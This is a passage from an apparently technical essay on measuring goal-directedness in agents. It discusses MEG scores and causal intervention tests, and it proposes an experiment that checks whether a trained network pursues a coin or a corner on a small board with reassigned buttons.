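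Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The records don't show how the three types with poor blood pressure would respond to treatment once the drug has improved it. In one model that fits the records, B works for two of the three types and A for none, so the AI should prescribe B. In another, A works for all three and B for none, so it should prescribe A. An observer can't tell from the records which model the AI has learned, so she can't predict its choice.

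Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If the change sets a variable to the value z, and the agent has no other information about the individual case, the condition for ruling out A is

P_B(z, success) > P_A(z, success) + 1 − P_A(z).

The left side is how often B would work if it failed in every case that didn't already have the value z. The right side is how often A would work if it succeeded in all of those cases. For the medical AI, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A, and she can't rule out B either.

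The result is different if the change affects few patients. Suppose nine types in ten already have good blood pressure, and among these B works for eight and A for four. B's success rate is at least 0.8 and A's is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so a grounded AI will not prescribe A. An observer can therefore extrapolate from the agent's observed behavior to a slightly altered environment, if the agent is competent and keeps the same goal. The follower example shows that a high MEG score alone does not justify either assumption.

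### Who chooses the changes

The follower's average score was zero because normal and swapped controls had equal weight. Its average is 0.55 across nine environments that only move the cheese and one that swaps the controls. Its average is −0.55 across nine environments that swap the controls in different ways, each reversing left and right, and one that leaves the controls normal. The tester's choice of environments therefore determines whether the follower looks goal-directed, even though the utility function never changes.

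Both theories include nearly every intervention instead of selecting some. The theorem of Kenton and colleagues allows any deterministic change to how a variable works, while Richens and Everitt use every mixture of local interventions, except changes to the utility function and the decision itself. No tester could run all of these. It is more practical to choose changes that bear on the prediction someone wants to make. Somebody buying a mouse trap needs to know whether the mouse will follow the cheese around the kitchen, and has little reason to care about swapped controls, which matter a great deal to somebody installing a steering program in cars that engineers keep modifying.

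The tester should also report the highest possible score in each environment. A score of zero may mean that the mouse has lost its goal if it could have scored 0.69, but not if it couldn't affect the cheese.

### How long the system may take to learn

Richens and Everitt's agent knows what has changed before it acts, while Kenton and colleagues' mouse learns from repeated runs. A learner's score can depend on how much time it is given to learn. Suppose a learner makes the wrong movement for ten runs after the swap and the right one from then on. Its signed score is zero over the first 20 runs, 0.37 over the first 100, and 0.69 if the tester counts only the runs after it has learned.

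Even a perfect reasoner can be slow to adapt. For example, a mouse that sees the cheese but runs on ice might go where it intends only three times in four. It initially thinks there is one chance in a hundred that its controls have been swapped. It misses the cheese a quarter of the time if they are normal and three quarters of the time if they are swapped, so each miss triples the odds of a swap and each success divides them by three. The odds start at 99 to 1 against a swap, and since 3⁴ is 81 and 3⁵ is 243, the mouse should switch once it has had five more misses than successes. After a real swap this takes ten runs on average. During those runs the mouse does the best it can with what it knows, but its score is negative.

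*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) studies planners that don't know which change has occurred. They keep a joint belief about the state of the world and which environment they are in, and update it as they act. The value of a plan keeps the same mathematical form as in ordinary planning with incomplete information, so existing methods still apply. For small problems, a tester could use such a planner as the standard of comparison. By that standard, taking ten runs to adapt would be the best a mouse could do on ice, but slow without ice.

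### Success everywhere

A system can have a goal without scoring perfectly under every intervention; otherwise, no animal would have one. A driver whose steering has been rewired may hit a tree before he learns to control the car, but he still wants to get home. *General agents contain world models* concludes that training an agent to generalize across a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder.

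The tester can use a profile to report the range of changes over which the score stays high, instead of just a pass or fail, much as Nagel described systems by the disturbances they can compensate for. Comparing profiles for several goals also helps to distinguish a missing ability from a different goal. The CoinRun network, for example, still reached the end of the level after the coin moved, so it was still competent. If a network's scores fall to zero for every goal the tester can think of, a loss of ability is more likely, though the tester may not have thought of the right goal.

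The amount of computation required is a harder problem. Ten environment features with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and to compute MEG the tester must be able to run other policies in each one. Testing a training process instead of a frozen network also requires training a new network for each combination. If each network needed 200 million steps, as the CoinRun network did, the total would be about 205 billion. Testers will have to pick the few environments where the competing explanations predict different behavior.

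### An experiment on one trained agent

The following experiment would apply both kinds of measure to the same network. The network has a memory and moves a player around an open 9-by-9 board that contains a coin, using four buttons, one for each direction. An episode consists of 20 attempts to reach the coin, each starting from a random square.

In training, the coin always lies in the top right corner. The buttons work normally in 80 percent of episodes. In the rest, the trainers randomly reassign the four buttons to the four directions at the start of the episode, choosing from the 24 possible assignments except the one that reverses every direction. After training, they freeze the network's parameters.

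The testers run the frozen network in two conditions, one where it keeps its memory and one where they clear its memory before every move. With its memory cleared, the network always acts as it would on the first move of an episode. It can't detect that the buttons have changed, so it should press them as if they were normal. The parameters are the same in both conditions, so any difference in the results comes from what the network can learn during an episode.

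For each condition, the testers compute the signed MEG toward the coin and toward the corner. The table shows the expected results for two networks that training could produce, one that seeks the coin and one that seeks the corner, if each has learned to work out what unfamiliar buttons do.

| Condition | Coin-seeking network | Corner-seeking network |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in the corner, normal buttons | High for both goals | High for both goals |
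| Coin elsewhere, normal buttons | High for the coin, low for the corner | High for the corner, low for the coin |
| Coin elsewhere, reversed buttons, memory kept | High for the coin after a few attempts | High for the corner after a few attempts |
| Coin elsewhere, reversed buttons, memory cleared | Negative for the coin | Negative for the corner |

With normal buttons, the network should score about the same with and without its memory, so an optimality measure would rate the two versions as equally goal-directed. With reversed buttons, their scores should differ, and only the version with memory would pass the short form of the intervention test. Moving the coin should show which goal the network pursues, which the intervention test alone can't show if both kinds of network adapt.

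The testers should score the first five attempts separately from the last five, because the network needs time to discover the reversal. They should also test the network on some of the reassigned buttons from training. If it handles those but not the reversal, it can adapt only over a limited range. If it handles neither, training has failed to produce an agent that adapts, and comparing the two versions is uninformative.

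This board has 81 squares, compared with CliffWorld's 40, so it is still small enough for exact calculation. The experiment also needs few runs, because even at 0.2 nats per move, 50 moves favor the goal over random movement by odds of about 22,000 to 1. It would be better to put the effort into training several networks from different random starting points, since the same training may lead one to seek the coin and another the corner.

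This design tests only the short form of Kenton and colleagues' definition. For their full procedure, the trainers would also have to vary which object earns points, and the testers would have to check that the network stops responding to these changes when its presses no longer move the player.

The testers should write down the conditions and both candidate goals before they see any results. If the network seeks neither the coin nor the corner, they may well find a third goal that fits the recorded moves, but they would need new boards to test it.
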